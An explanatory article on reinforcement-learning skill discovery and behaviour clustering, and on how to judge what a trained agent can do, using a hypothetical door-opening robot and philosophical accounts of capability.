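# What a reinforcement-learning agent's skills reveal about what it can do

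## Skills, repertoires and behaviour clusters

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns behaviour by trial and error. The agent acts on an environment, such as a video game, a simulated body or a real warehouse. A designer writes a rule that assigns a number, the reward, to what happens after each action, and training adjusts the agent to increase its total reward. This total measures how well the agent does at the rewarded task, but it is a poor guide to what else the agent can do. Researchers have looked for a better guide by breaking an agent's behaviour into recognisable pieces, called skills, such as fetching a key or walking backwards. The set of skills that a given method finds for an agent is the agent's repertoire.

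### Agents, policies and trajectories

A hypothetical robot starts in one room of a two-room flat, with a locked door between the rooms. The starting room also holds a key and a crate that the robot can push. The designer gives a reward of 1 when the door opens and nothing otherwise.

At each discrete time step, the agent receives the state of the environment, which here consists of the positions of the robot, the key and the crate, and whether the door is locked. It then selects an action, such as turning the wheels slightly or closing the gripper. The environment moves to a new state and returns a reward. The usual formal model of this loop is the Markov decision process, in which the probability of the next state, $p(s' \mid s, a)$, depends only on the present state $s$ and the action $a$.

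A policy is the rule by which the agent selects its actions: $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, and training consists of changing the network's numerical weights so as to raise the expected return,

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

where $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that arrives on the fiftieth step counts for about 0.61, so training favours quick routes to the door.

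One complete run, from a starting state to an end state, is an episode. The record of a run is a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, \dots, s_T)$. Kim, Park and Kim (2021), in *Unsupervised Skill Discovery with Bottleneck Option Learning*, write the probability of a trajectory under a given policy as

$$p(\tau) = p(s_0) \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

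The formula combines where runs start, what the policy does, and how the environment responds. Only the policy belongs to the agent, so if someone moves the crate in front of the key, the same robot with the same weights will leave different recordings. The formula does not include the reward, which shaped the policy during training but has no further effect on what the robot does once the weights stop changing.

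### Options and skills

Single actions are too small a unit for describing an agent's behaviour to a person. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), a survey by Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, uses the example of a robot navigating a building. The forces at its joints are very hard to interpret, but anyone can follow "reach the stairs" and then "descend to the first floor".

The standard formal unit for these longer stretches is the option, which Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) defined in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*. An option has three parts, $\langle \mathcal{I}, \pi, \beta \rangle$. The initiation set $\mathcal{I}$ contains the states in which the option may start. The policy $\pi$ selects actions while the option runs. The termination condition $\beta$ gives the probability of stopping in each state. After each action, the environment moves to a new state $s'$, and the option ends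 with probability $\beta(s')$ or otherwise continues. When it ends, the agent can take a different option.

One example of an option is opening a door. The option can start only where a door is present. Its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and it ends when the agent recognises that the door is open. The starting conditions matter because they limit the situations the policy has to cover. For example, an engineer who writes a routine for docking a mobile robot with its battery charger might define it only for states in which the charger is within sight, so the routine needs no instructions for the rest of the building. The routine might then stop either when the robot docks or when it loses sight of the charger.

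A single action is also an option, one that always stops after one step, so an agent can choose between actions and longer options in the same way. Two options can also form a longer one, provided that the first ends in a state where the second may start. In the two-room flat, "fetch key" followed by "open door" forms such an option, but the sequence fails if the robot drops the key halfway.

Choosing among options instead of actions can greatly reduce the number of decisions a problem requires. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) presents Wayfarer, an agent that learns its own options while it plays. In the first room of the game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to reach a key. This takes about 70 correct decisions when choosing one action at a time, but only a handful when choosing among Wayfarer's options.

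Few researchers specify all three parts carefully. Wayfarer's options stop with the same fixed probability at every step, and Klissarov and colleagues note that many methods simply let an option start anywhere. This may be harmless for an agent learning to play a game, but it matters more to somebody who wants to read a repertoire as a list of abilities. The initiation set records the circumstances an option is meant for, so without it the list omits the conditions under which each behaviour works.

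"Skill" is a looser word than "option", but it generally means a policy, or a way of running one, that produces a recognisable stretch of behaviour. Klissarov and colleagues observe that researchers have mostly used it informally for any behaviour extended in time, while Kim and colleagues treat the two words as synonyms. *Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) uses it for a policy that has one extra input held fixed and changes the environment's state in a consistent way. The extra input is a skill code, usually written $z$, and the policy becomes $\pi(a \mid s, z)$. A single network can then hold many skills. For example, the robot might drive to the key when $z = 3$ and push the crate when $z = 7$.

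### Two routes to a repertoire

One way to get a repertoire is to train for it, as in skill discovery, where the agent receives no task reward and the training signal favours many distinct skills. DIAYN, the method of Eysenbach and colleagues, rewards the agent for visiting states from which a second network can guess the active skill code. Wayfarer is a mixed case because the game's score trains the part of the system that decides when to use an option, but the options come from the structure of what the agent observes and do not depend on the score.

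Wayfarer also shows that an agent's repertoire can hold more than its score suggests. The agent never achieved a positive return in the game Pitfall!. Yet when Lintunen and Machado let individual options run without stopping, a fifth of the way through training, they found one that crossed a deadly puddle, one that leapt over holes and climbed back out after falling in, and one that travelled underground. These cases are hand-picked, and Lintunen and Machado call this kind of evidence anecdotal.

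The other way is to record what an already trained agent does and let an algorithm group the trajectories, or pieces of them, by a measure of similarity. Each group is a behaviour cluster. *Discovering Behavioral Modes in Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Using Trajectory Clustering* (2024) used the policy network's internal representation of its observations, and grouped whole trajectories to catch patterns that extend over time. In *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025) applied another version to recordings of partly trained agents. One of their environments was a small grid world with a lava obstacle and two goals. The algorithm returned numbered clusters, which the researchers described as "Crossing lava", "Running into obstacle/wall" and the less informative "Exploration Variety".

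Software testers have begun to use the same idea. In *Learning from the Test*, He, Shi and colleagues (2026) looked for starting states from which a rival agent collected more reward than the agent under test. They then clustered the tested agent's runs from those states and treated each cluster as one behavioural pattern. The number of patterns depended heavily on the threshold for how different two runs could be and still share a cluster, so the size of an agent's repertoire is partly the analyst's choice. For CartPole, a simple task of balancing a pole on a cart, the average count was about 100 at the strictest threshold and about 4 at the loosest.

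Specialists draw the line between the two routes slightly differently. Zhu, Vanniasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Discovery of Interpretable Skills from Multi-Task Trajectories*, divide the field into online methods, in which the agent learns skills by interacting with its environment, and offline methods, which work from a fixed set of recordings and often resemble clustering. But their own offline method trains a new policy on the segments it finds, so whoever or whatever produced the recordings is of secondary interest. Rishav and colleagues make a related complaint that earlier offline work aims more at reusing skills than at giving people behaviours they can interpret. When judging what an agent can do, the purpose of the sorting matters more than whether the data were live or recorded.

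An investigator can call up a discovered skill again by reusing its code. For example, one can set $z = 7$, start the robot in a different corner, and watch whether it still pushes the crate. A behaviour cluster is only a group of recordings, and the network that produced them may have no input that would call the behaviour up again. But clustering does describe the agent being studied. Skill discovery describes an agent trained to behave in varied ways, and its skills are at best indirect evidence about a different agent, such as one already in use opening doors, even when both control the same body in the same rooms.

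### What researchers hope to learn

Most work on skills aims to speed up learning on later tasks, but some researchers also see skills as a source of knowledge about agents and their environments. Eysenbach and colleagues remark that it is hard to determine which tasks an agent should be able to learn in an unfamiliar environment, and that skill discovery "partially answers this question". Kim and colleagues suggest that discovered skills could help people understand environments by providing sets of interpretable behaviours.

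Suppose a robot is trained in the flat with no reward for opening the door, and it learns a skill that reliably pushes the crate. The claim about tasks then implies that a robot with that body, in those rooms, can learn at least some tasks that involve moving the crate. Because the claim is about what further training could produce, it doesn't imply that a robot trained only to open the door could already push the crate to a chosen spot.

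An agent's repertoire can also reveal something about its environment. A newcomer who had never seen the flat, but had watched the agent carry the key and pass through the door, could infer that the key is portable and that a second room exists. Keys and doorways are common examples in this literature. Klissarov and colleagues describe both as bottlenecks, small sets of states that an agent must pass through to reach a larger region.

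Both claims appear among the papers' reasons for doing the work. Kim and colleagues list theirs last of four, after making rewards easier to design, helping exploration and solving later tasks. The two papers' experiments mostly measure how distinct the skills are and how much they help with later tasks. The claims are plausible, but good results on those measures do not establish them.

### Two hundred runs

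Suppose the robot has finished training for the door and its weights are fixed. An observer records 200 runs in the flat and sorts them by what happened.

| What the robot did | Runs |
|---|---|
| Opened the door | 150 |
| Wandered until time ran out | 44 |
| Pushed the crate | 4 |
| Threw the key out of reach | 1 |
| Wedged the crate in the doorway | 1 |

The table describes observed behaviour, meaning what the robot did with fixed weights under the conditions of the recording. It is harder to use the table to infer the robot's capabilities, which are roughly the things it would reliably do if its behaviour were directed at them.

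Even the 150 successes at opening the door may all depend on the key lying where it lay during training, and the same policy also produced the 44 aimless runs. The row also combines several tasks (finding the key, gripping it, carrying it and turning it in the lock), and the count doesn't show whether the robot could do any of them separately.

The crate pushes are harder to interpret. Nobody rewarded the robot for moving the crate, so four pushes in 200 runs could come from a controlled ability that the robot seldom has reason to use. They could equally be collisions on the way to the key.

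A cautious owner might care most about the two events that happened once each, since either could shut somebody out of the second room. Rare events can appear in one batch of recordings and be absent from the next. If the robot wedges the crate in the doorway in one run out of every 200 on average, and the runs are independent, then about 37 per cent of all batches of 200 will contain no such run. A second observer's table might easily lack that row, and perhaps have some other rare event in its place. Neither table would have an entry for carrying the key into the second room and leaving it there if the robot never did so while being recorded. We couldn't tell from that absence whether the robot is unable to do it or nothing in those runs led it to. Nor can we tell from one blocked doorway whether the robot could block it every time if someone set it to, or whether the crate just happened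 to stick.

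## What it means to say that an agent can do something

Someone who says "the robot can block the doorway" may mean only that it has done so, which is a claim about observed behaviour. They may mean that the robot, with its present weights, would reliably block the doorway if its behaviour were directed at that result, which is a claim about capability. Or they may mean that it would learn to block the doorway if it were trained further in the same flat, which is a claim about trainable behaviour. Any of these claims can be true while another is false, and they need different evidence.

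### Three claims in one sentence

An accurate recording is enough to establish observed behaviour. The robot blocked the doorway in one of the 200 runs, and this counts as observed behaviour even if it was an accident. But if it was an accident, the robot may well lack the capability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* gives the philosopher Anthony Kenny's example of a hopeless darts player, who may hit the bullseye once in a lifetime without having the ability to hit it.

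A capability can also exist without appearing in any recording. Suppose the robot's network takes a skill code and all 200 runs used $z = 3$. With $z = 7$, the same weights might push the crate into the doorway every time, yet this could easily be absent from another thousand runs with $z = 3$. To find out, an investigator has to hold the weights fixed and change the conditions, for instance by trying other skill codes or starting the robot beside the crate.

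The direct way to test whether a behaviour is trainable is to train the agent to do it. If no code or starting position makes the robot carry the key into the second room and leave it there, but a few thousand more episodes with a suitable reward would, then the behaviour is trainable, although the agent that performs it has new weights. A failed training run does not show that the behaviour is untrainable, because a longer run or a better reward might have worked.

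Some observed behaviour is not even trainable. In another of Kenny's examples, a person can pick a card that is either red or black from a pack, but cannot pick a red card on request. If the cards lie face down with identical backs, the person will still draw a red card about half the time, and practice will not raise that rate.

Anything an agent can already do is trainable in the trivial sense that it needs no more training, but further training can also destroy a capability. Experiments in *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues, 2025) separate all three claims. A behavioural foundation model is an agent that has learned many policies in one network without a task reward, with a skill code $z$ to select among them. When a user supplies a new reward $r(s)$, the standard procedure approximates it as a weighted sum of state features the agent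 has already learned, $r(s) \approx \varphi(s)^\top z_r$, and uses the weights $z_r$ as the code. Sikchi and colleagues started from this default code and searched for a better one while the agent acted in the task, leaving the policy network's weights unchanged.

Across 64 tasks, most of them for a simulated humanoid body, the search improved performance by 10 to 40 per cent within a few tens of episodes. The same weights could therefore do more than the default code had shown. When the researchers updated the policy network instead, performance fell sharply at first. Within a few steps, the humanoid agents lost abilities that they did not quickly recover. Judging the original humanoid agents by these early retraining results would have missed capabilities they already had. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) extends the search from one good behaviour to a repertoire.

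### Reliability, competence and coincidence

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin work out what a capability claim requires. They mainly discuss language models, and researchers who design evaluations have since taken up their definition, as in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) and *Just aware enough* (2026). Harding and Sharadin begin with a crude test, by which a system has an ability if it succeeds at a single task and lacks it if it fails. Their three requirements correct the faults in this test.

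They illustrate the requirements with Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. If Kevin correctly identifies one forgery, he may have guessed. The more reliably he succeeds over a range of cases, the stronger the evidence that he has the ability. Harding and Sharadin make the same point with an imaginary model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every piece of text at random from its vocabulary. UNIFORM has some chance of giving any correct answer that a language model gives, but hardly any claims about what UNIFORM can do are true.

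Next, they require a distinction between competence and performance, which they take from the linguist Noam Chomsky. Competence is the underlying ability, and performance is what the system does with it on a given occasion. Kevin doesn't lose his ability when the light is poor or he is distracted. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a test about other people's false beliefs because she misunderstands the wording. Language models are similarly sensitive to how a user phrases a request, so one failure is weak evidence that a model lacks the ability.

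Reliable success can still be a coincidence. Kevin might have memorised the label of every vase in the test, or he might be separating worn vases from well-preserved ones in a collection where the worn ones all happen to be forgeries. Either way, he would score highly but be unable to detect forgeries elsewhere. Harding and Sharadin add that if a shortcut gives the right answer for every possible vase, then using it is a way of detecting forgeries.

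Reinforcement-learning agents take such shortcuts, for example in the Atari game Pong. The computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle up and down to follow the ball, so the paddle's height is a good clue to the ball's height, and trained agents turned out to rely on it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the opponent stays still while the ball travels towards the agent. A player who watches the ball can ignore the change, but the agents' performance drops. Maps of the parts of the screen that most influence an agent's choices would not have exposed the shortcut, because they highlight the ball as well as both paddles.

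Blüml and colleagues also changed 15 Atari games in ways meant mostly to make them easier, such as stopping all the cars in a game about crossing a road. People who had practised the original games for 10 to 15 minutes improved on 13 of the 15. IMPALA, which held up best among the agents that play from raw images, lost more than half its performance on 10. These drops show that the original scores were poor evidence of general ability, but most don't show why the agents did worse, since an unfamiliar picture might disrupt a network whatever strategy it had learned. The Pong result is more informative because the change targets one suspected shortcut. The Pong agents could reliably beat the standard opponent, but they lacked the more general ability to return a ball.

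### The conditional analysis

Before testing Kevin, somebody has to decide which vases to show him and what counts as a correct answer. Harding and Sharadin call this choice an operationalisation construct, and each task it generates a query. The construct has construct validity if the results are evidence about the ability in question. Kevin's results on Yuan vases are evidence about his ability to spot Ming forgeries only if the two kinds of vase are sufficiently alike. The results of a valid construct should also agree with those of other tests of the same ability, and differ from those of tests of other abilities.

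The circumstances in which a system meets the queries are its background conditions. Kevin's include the lighting and the time he has with each vase, while a language model's include the wording of the prompt and the method for choosing among likely next words. Harding and Sharadin believe that most practitioners work with a simple definition: a model can do $X$ if there are some background conditions in which it reliably does $X$. This definition allows for Kevin's bad days, but it also credits him with an ability if he has memorised the answers. They therefore add a condition. For a model $M$, and an ability $X$ that an investigator has made testable through a construct $c$,

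$$M \text{ can do } X_c \iff \exists B:\ \text{reliably across queries } q,\ \ D(q,B) \rightarrow S(q,B).$$

Here $B$ is a set of background conditions. $D(q,B)$ holds when the best explanation of the model's output is that the output is directed at doing $X_c$, and $S(q,B)$ holds when the output succeeds at $X_c$. Harding and Sharadin use "tries" to do $X$ as shorthand for $D$ holding. A model then has a capability if, in some suitable conditions, it reliably succeeds when it tries.

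A good explanation of an output predicts how the output would have differed in other circumstances. Harding and Sharadin use this idea in a behavioural test for whether a model is trying to do $X$. The output should change when an investigator changes the input in a way that is relevant to $X$, and stay the same when the change is irrelevant. Suppose that a user asks a language model for 23 + 34 and it answers 57. If the model is adding, replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer, but rewording the question as "the sum of 23 and 34" should not.

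If the user had first told the model to answer 57 to everything, the answer would still be correct, but it would not change when 23 becomes 24. If the user had instead asked for a random number between 50 and 60, a correct 57 would be luck, and rewording the question would probably produce a different number. Neither answer is evidence that the model can add. A model that never carries could pass the test and still get many sums wrong, because the test checks only whether the model is trying to add.

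In Harding and Sharadin's procedure, an investigator generates many queries and runs them under several sets of background conditions. The investigator then discards the outputs that fail a test, fixed in advance, of whether the model was trying to do the task. If the model reliably succeeds on the remaining queries in at least one set of conditions, it has the capability. Otherwise, the investigator concludes that the model lacks it. This negative result is harder to establish than a positive one because the definition covers every suitable set of conditions, and an investigator can try only some of them.

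### Translating the account to a robot

Harding and Sharadin do not settle which test for trying would suit models trained by reinforcement learning. Most of their scheme is easy to apply to these models, because an agent with fixed weights can take the place of the language model.

| Part of the account | Language model doing addition | Robot opening a door |
|---|---|---|
| Query | A pair of numbers | A placement of the robot and the key |
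| Background conditions | Prompt wording, method of choosing words | Rest of the start state, goal input, skill code, randomness, time limit |
| Output | A piece of text | A trajectory |
| Success | The correct sum | An open door |

The start state belongs partly to the query and partly to the background. If the claim is that the robot can open the door wherever the key lies, the key's position is part of the query and the lighting is part of the background. Randomness comes from the policy, which may sample its actions, and from the environment, where a wheel may slip.

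A robot that samples its actions will rarely repeat a trajectory exactly, even if nothing relevant has changed, and any robot that still opens the door after someone moves the key must take a different route. An investigator should therefore adjust the behavioural test by deciding beforehand which features of a trajectory should change and which should stay the same, then comparing those features over repeated runs.

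A goal input tells an agent which result to pursue, so changing it is normally a relevant change. But success at a stated goal does not show that the agent used the statement. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaced every written instruction in LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for robot arms, with a generic command such as "do something". The policy $\pi_{0.5}$ still succeeded in 72.8 per cent of runs on the group of long tasks, but in only 10.8 per cent on the group in which the goal varies. A likely reason is that in many of the long tasks the policy can work out what to do from the scene alone. Policies for LIBERO usually learn from demonstrations, not from reward, but the same problem arises for any agent with a goal input.

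Some policies fail both parts of the behavioural test. The *LIBERO PRO* project replaced a bottle of salad dressing with alphabet soup, and the robot grasped the soup as if it were the dressing. *Dismantling the Illusion of Vision-Language-Action Models Competence via Explicit Distributional Shifts* describes high-scoring policies that ignore changes in meaning and break down after trivial changes to the surroundings. Under this test, the successes of such a policy would be weak evidence that its behaviour was directed at the stated task.

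### Can the robot open the door?

Suppose the claim is that the robot can open the locked door within 500 steps, wherever the robot and the key start in the first room. A fuller capability description would also list the preconditions and effects, but this is enough for a test. The investigator chooses a range of starting positions for the robot and the key, keeps the crate out of the way, and holds any skill code constant.

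The next step is to consider other explanations for the robot's 150 recorded successes. If the key always lay in the north corner during training, the network might have learned a fixed routine of driving north, closing the gripper and driving to the door. In the usual layout, this routine works as well as looking for the key. Moving the key to the south corner tests which explanation is right, because a robot following the fixed routine will still drive north and close its gripper on empty floor.

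Leaving the door unlocked is another relevant change. A robot whose behaviour is directed at opening the door might go straight there, while one that has only learned a fixed sequence will fetch the key first. If a robot fetches the key and then opens the door, the investigator can still conclude that it can open a locked door, but should be more careful about saying that it tries to get the door open by whatever means are available. Repainting the walls or moving the crate from one harmless place to another should make no difference to whether the door opens.

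Suppose the investigator finds that the robot tries to open the door in 160 of 200 new runs and succeeds in 152. The success rate among attempts is 95 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 90 to 98 per cent. If the robot tried only 12 times and succeeded 11 times, the rate would be 92 per cent, but the interval would run from about 61 to almost 100 per cent. Harding and Sharadin likewise advise caution when a model attempts a task on only a narrow range of queries.

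The robot's success rate in the original 200 runs depends on which runs count as attempts. Leaving aside the six odd runs with the crate and the key, the robot succeeded in 150 runs and wandered until time ran out in 44. If it was searching for the key in all 44, it succeeded in 150 of 194 attempts, or about 77 per cent. If the wandering was not directed at the door at all, the success rate could be 100 per cent. An investigator who counted a run as an attempt only once the robot reached the lock with the key would exclude many failures and make the robot look more capable than it is. This is a good reason to decide what counts as an attempt before looking at the results.

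### Abilities that an agent never tries to use

Philosophers have long defined ability in terms of what a person would do if they tried. The simple version, that someone can do $X$ exactly when they would do $X$ if they tried, has well-known problems. In 1956 J. L. Austin drew attention to abilities that fail on a particular occasion. A good golfer who tries to sink an easy putt and misses still has the ability to sink it, even though it is false that they would have sunk it if they tried. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, give the similar case of someone who can do a handstand but falls over when they try one on a rocking boat.

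Harding and Sharadin's version handles these cases fairly well because it requires reliable success in some set of background conditions. One missed putt doesn't rule out the ability, and neither does failure on a boat if the person succeeds on dry land. If the robot usually drops the key when the floor is oily, it may still be able to open the door when the floor is dry.

Keith Lehrer's objection is more troublesome. He imagined a man so averse to small red sweets, perhaps because they look like drops of blood, that he cannot choose to take one. If the man did choose to, he would succeed, but it seems wrong to say that he is able to take one. A policy might be in the same position. Its network could contain everything needed to push the crate accurately, even though no start state, goal input or skill code ever triggers that behaviour.

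Harding and Sharadin discuss a language model whose training was so effective that it never tries to produce hate speech, however a user prompts it. We might want to say that it has lost the ability, even if it would succeed if it tried. They suggest borrowing a fix from other philosophers, which requires that some action be practically available to the model that would typically lead to $X$ if the model tried that action. For a language model, they propose measuring an action's availability by its probability. The same measure would work for a robot that samples its actions, but availability would then be a matter of degree, so somebody would have to choose a cut-off.

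The repair also prevents an agent from counting as able to do something merely because it never tries. On the usual logical reading, "if $D$, then $S$" is true whenever $D$ is false, so a robot that never attempted anything would satisfy the condition for every ability, including flying. A usable definition has to require that attempts occur, or at least that they are available.

Philosophers still disagree about whether an unused mechanism in an agent's network gives it an ability. Vetter and Jaster argue that, in at least one important sense of ability, an agent must be able to initiate the action, so a mechanism that nothing can set off is not enough. An engineer may still want to know about the mechanism, because a little extra training might connect it to the rest of the network. Harding and Sharadin count the retrained network as a new model, but they accept that when very little training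 brings out a behaviour, this is indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability. They suggest that how much computation is needed could measure how hard the ability is to bring out.

Harding and Sharadin's account does not depend on whether a robot can literally "try" to do something. They use the word for something weaker than an act of will, and their account needs only a comparison of explanations, such as whether the key's position or a fixed routine better predicts where the robot drives. A more serious problem is that behaviour may never show which explanation is correct. Two explanations can make the same predictions in every test run so far, and an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal may look the same as one that pursues the right goal until the two goals conflict. For such cases, Harding and Sharadin recommend looking inside the network and intervening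 on its internal representations.

### Choosing the conditions

The definition requires only one suitable set of background conditions, so whether an agent counts as able to do something depends heavily on which sets are allowed. An investigator who starts the robot with its gripper already turning the key in the lock will see the door open nearly every time. This is like giving a language model a prompt that contains the answer. Requiring that the behaviour be directed at the task helps to rule out such cases, but the investigator still has to notice that most of the task was already complete at the start.

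Whether an agent can do something depends partly on whether the question is about a general or a specific ability, a distinction made in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry. A trained tennis player without a racquet has the general ability to serve, but not the specific ability to serve here and now. Harding and Sharadin similarly take into account the settings in which people use a model. If an auctioneer shows Kevin only vases that Kevin has memorised, he can do that job even though he lacks the general ability to detect forgeries. Conversely, a safety switch might cut the robot's motors whenever the robot approached the doorway with the crate. The robot and switch together could not block the doorway, but the policy might retain the general ability to do so.

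Recent robot results show how much the choice of test conditions can matter. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) varies seven kinds of condition, including the lighting, the camera's position and the robot's starting pose. A policy described in *ΔWAM* (2026) succeeded in 98.2 per cent of runs in the original setting and 87.8 per cent across the changed ones. It succeeded in 96.2 per cent when the robot's starting pose changed, but only 60.9 per cent when the camera moved. That last figure may be irrelevant to a factory with a fixed camera, but it matters much more to someone who plans to mount the camera on a moving vehicle.

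No general rule determines which conditions count. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, notes that evaluators have considerable freedom even in deciding what a capability is, and recommends that they justify and report their choices. In the door test, they would report the success rate along with the range of key positions, the time limit and the rule for recognising an attempt. Another investigator could then reject the range of key positions as too narrow without disputing the measurements.

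The required level of reliability also depends on what is at stake. Harding and Sharadin note that for some harmful capabilities, such as producing hate speech, people may be concerned if a model does it in any situation at all. The owner of the flat could reasonably take this view of the blocked doorway. If the robot wedges the crate there once in 200 runs and makes 20 runs a day, it will shut somebody in or out about once every ten days, whether or not it could block the doorway on request.

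## How agents are trained to discover skills, and what the skills have shown

An investigator can test whether a robot can block a doorway only if someone has first thought of that possibility. Skill discovery does not need a list of behaviours to test for, because it rewards the agent for behaving in varied ways.

In 2016, variational intrinsic control gave the agent a skill code at the start of each run and rewarded the agent when a second network could infer the code from the run's final state. Two years later, DIAYN extended the idea from grid worlds to simulated robots. Many later methods have kept DIAYN's basic design but changed how the agent is rewarded.

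### Rewarding skills for being recognisable

Training with DIAYN repeats a short cycle:

1. The program draws a skill code $z$ from a fixed distribution $p(z)$, in which every code is equally likely, and keeps it for the whole episode.
2. The policy $\pi(a \mid s, z)$ receives the code along with the state and selects actions.
3. A second network, the discriminator, receives each state the agent visits, without the code, and outputs a probability $q(z \mid s)$ for every code.
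4. The agent receives the reward $r = \log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z)$ for the code it is following.
5. The policy's weights change so as to increase this reward, and the discriminator's weights change so as to make its guesses more accurate.

With 50 codes, $-\log p(z)$ is about 3.9. The agent earns the full 3.9 if the discriminator is certain of the right code, 3.2 if it gives that code a probability of one half, and nothing if it does no better than chance. Suppose the robot in the two-room flat stays near the key when $z = 3$ and beside the crate when $z = 7$. Both skills will soon earn high rewards. Another skill that keeps the robot by the crate will earn less until it takes the robot somewhere else.

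Eysenbach and colleagues derive the reward from the mutual information between states and codes, which measures how much seeing the state reduces an observer's uncertainty about the code:

$$I(S;Z) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid S) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z \mid s) - \log p(z)\right].$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and the average runs over codes drawn from $p(z)$ and the states that each code's skill visits. Computing $p(z \mid s)$ exactly would require knowing how often every skill visits every state, so DIAYN uses the discriminator's estimate $q(z \mid s)$ instead. This substitution can never raise the average, because

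$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z \mid s)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\log q(z \mid s)\right] = \mathbb{E}_s\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid s)\big)\right] \geq 0,$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the mismatch between two distributions and is never negative. It follows that

$$I(S;Z) \geq \mathbb{E}\left[\log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z)\right],$$

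and the expression in the brackets is the DIAYN reward. Training the policy pushes this lower bound up, and training the discriminator brings it closer to the true mutual information. The two networks benefit from the same outcome, which avoids much of the instability of methods that set two networks against each other.

The term $-\log p(z)$ matters even though it is the same for every code. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so without this term the agent could not earn more than zero at any step. It would then do best to end every episode as soon as possible, for instance by falling over.

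DIAYN also adds a small bonus for acting randomly, which makes the full objective $I(S;Z) + H(A \mid S) - I(A;Z \mid S)$, or equivalently $H(Z) - H(Z \mid S) + H(A \mid S, Z)$. A skill that acts randomly can stay recognisable only if it keeps well away from the states that other skills visit, because otherwise a few chance actions would take it into those states. The discriminator receives only states because some actions have no visible effect. For example, an onlooker can't tell how hard a robot arm is gripping a cup if the cup doesn't move.

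Skills may still share part of a route. In one DIAYN experiment, the agent started in a narrow hallway that led to a large room. Every skill took the agent through the hallway, where the skills were hard to tell apart, because the agent could get more reward once they spread out in the room.

### Half-cheetahs, hoppers and ants

Eysenbach and colleagues tried DIAYN on three standard simulated bodies. The half-cheetah, a flat two-legged runner, learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips and fall over. The one-legged hopper learned to balance, hop in both directions and dive. The four-legged ant learned to jump and to walk along many kinds of curve, but it did not learn to walk in a straight line.

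Some skills also solved benchmark tasks whose rewards the agent had never received. In a task that requires balancing a pole on a moving cart, several skills kept the pole up at different places along the track, and others did so while rocking the cart back and forth. In another, an underpowered car has to climb a hill. Most of the successful skills reversed the car first to gather speed, but some drove it forwards, let it roll back and then tried again. The agent could not identify the useful skills itself, so the researchers found them by scoring every skill with the task's reward.

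Such scores can be misleading. Skills that kept the hopper hopping or just standing for a whole episode scored at least 1,000, the bottom of the range that standard algorithms reach when they train on the hopper's reward. The ant's benchmark rewards survival and penalizes effort, so untrained ants that did nothing scored close to 1,000. The discovered skills scored less because they made the ant run around, so its scores alone would wrongly suggest that it had learned nothing.

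A second policy quickly learned to get the half-cheetah over a row of hurdles by combining its skills, choosing a new one every ten steps. Eysenbach and colleagues also used the discriminator to find the skill most likely to have produced the states in a recorded expert demonstration. The skills chosen this way reproduced standing upright, flipping and falling on the face. The agent had learned no skill for a handstand, although the handstand demonstration showed that its body could do one.

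The number of skills that DIAYN learns depends on whether $p(z)$, the distribution from which skill codes are drawn, stays fixed during training. Variational intrinsic control had adjusted $p(z)$ so that codes with more distinctive skills came up more often. When Eysenbach and colleagues made this change to DIAYN, starting from 50 equally likely codes, the effective number of skills fell roughly tenfold. They defined this number as $e^{H(Z)}$, which is 50 if all the codes are equally likely and 1 if the same code always comes up. Skills that are already easy to recognise get more practice and become even easier to recognise, while codes that rarely come up hardly improve.

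Keeping $p(z)$ fixed prevents this, but it also holds the effective number at 50 by definition. That number is therefore a count of the codes the agent practises, and those codes could still produce far fewer than 50 behaviours that a person would tell apart.

### Discovery as an audit

The best reason for using skill discovery as an audit is that it can produce behaviour nobody thought to test for. Someone testing a machine built for running might never check whether it can do a backflip. DIAYN produced backflips without a reward written for them, and Eysenbach and colleagues note that such rewards are hard to write. Skill discovery has gaps too, but they come from its training objective rather than from what test writers overlook, so each method may catch things the other misses.

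Suppose the owner of the flat runs DIAYN in an accurate simulation of the robot and its rooms, and the robot wedges the crate in the doorway when given code 12. The owner now knows, before training the robot again, that it is strong enough to do this, that the crate fits, and that training can produce this behaviour even if nobody rewards it.

A discovered repertoire is direct evidence only about the network that learned it, and the weights of the robot that already opens the door played no part in the experiment. For that robot, code 12 is at most evidence that it could be trained to move the crate. Even that evidence is indirect, because DIAYN started from random weights, and a network already trained on the door might learn to move the crate more easily than a fresh one, or less easily.

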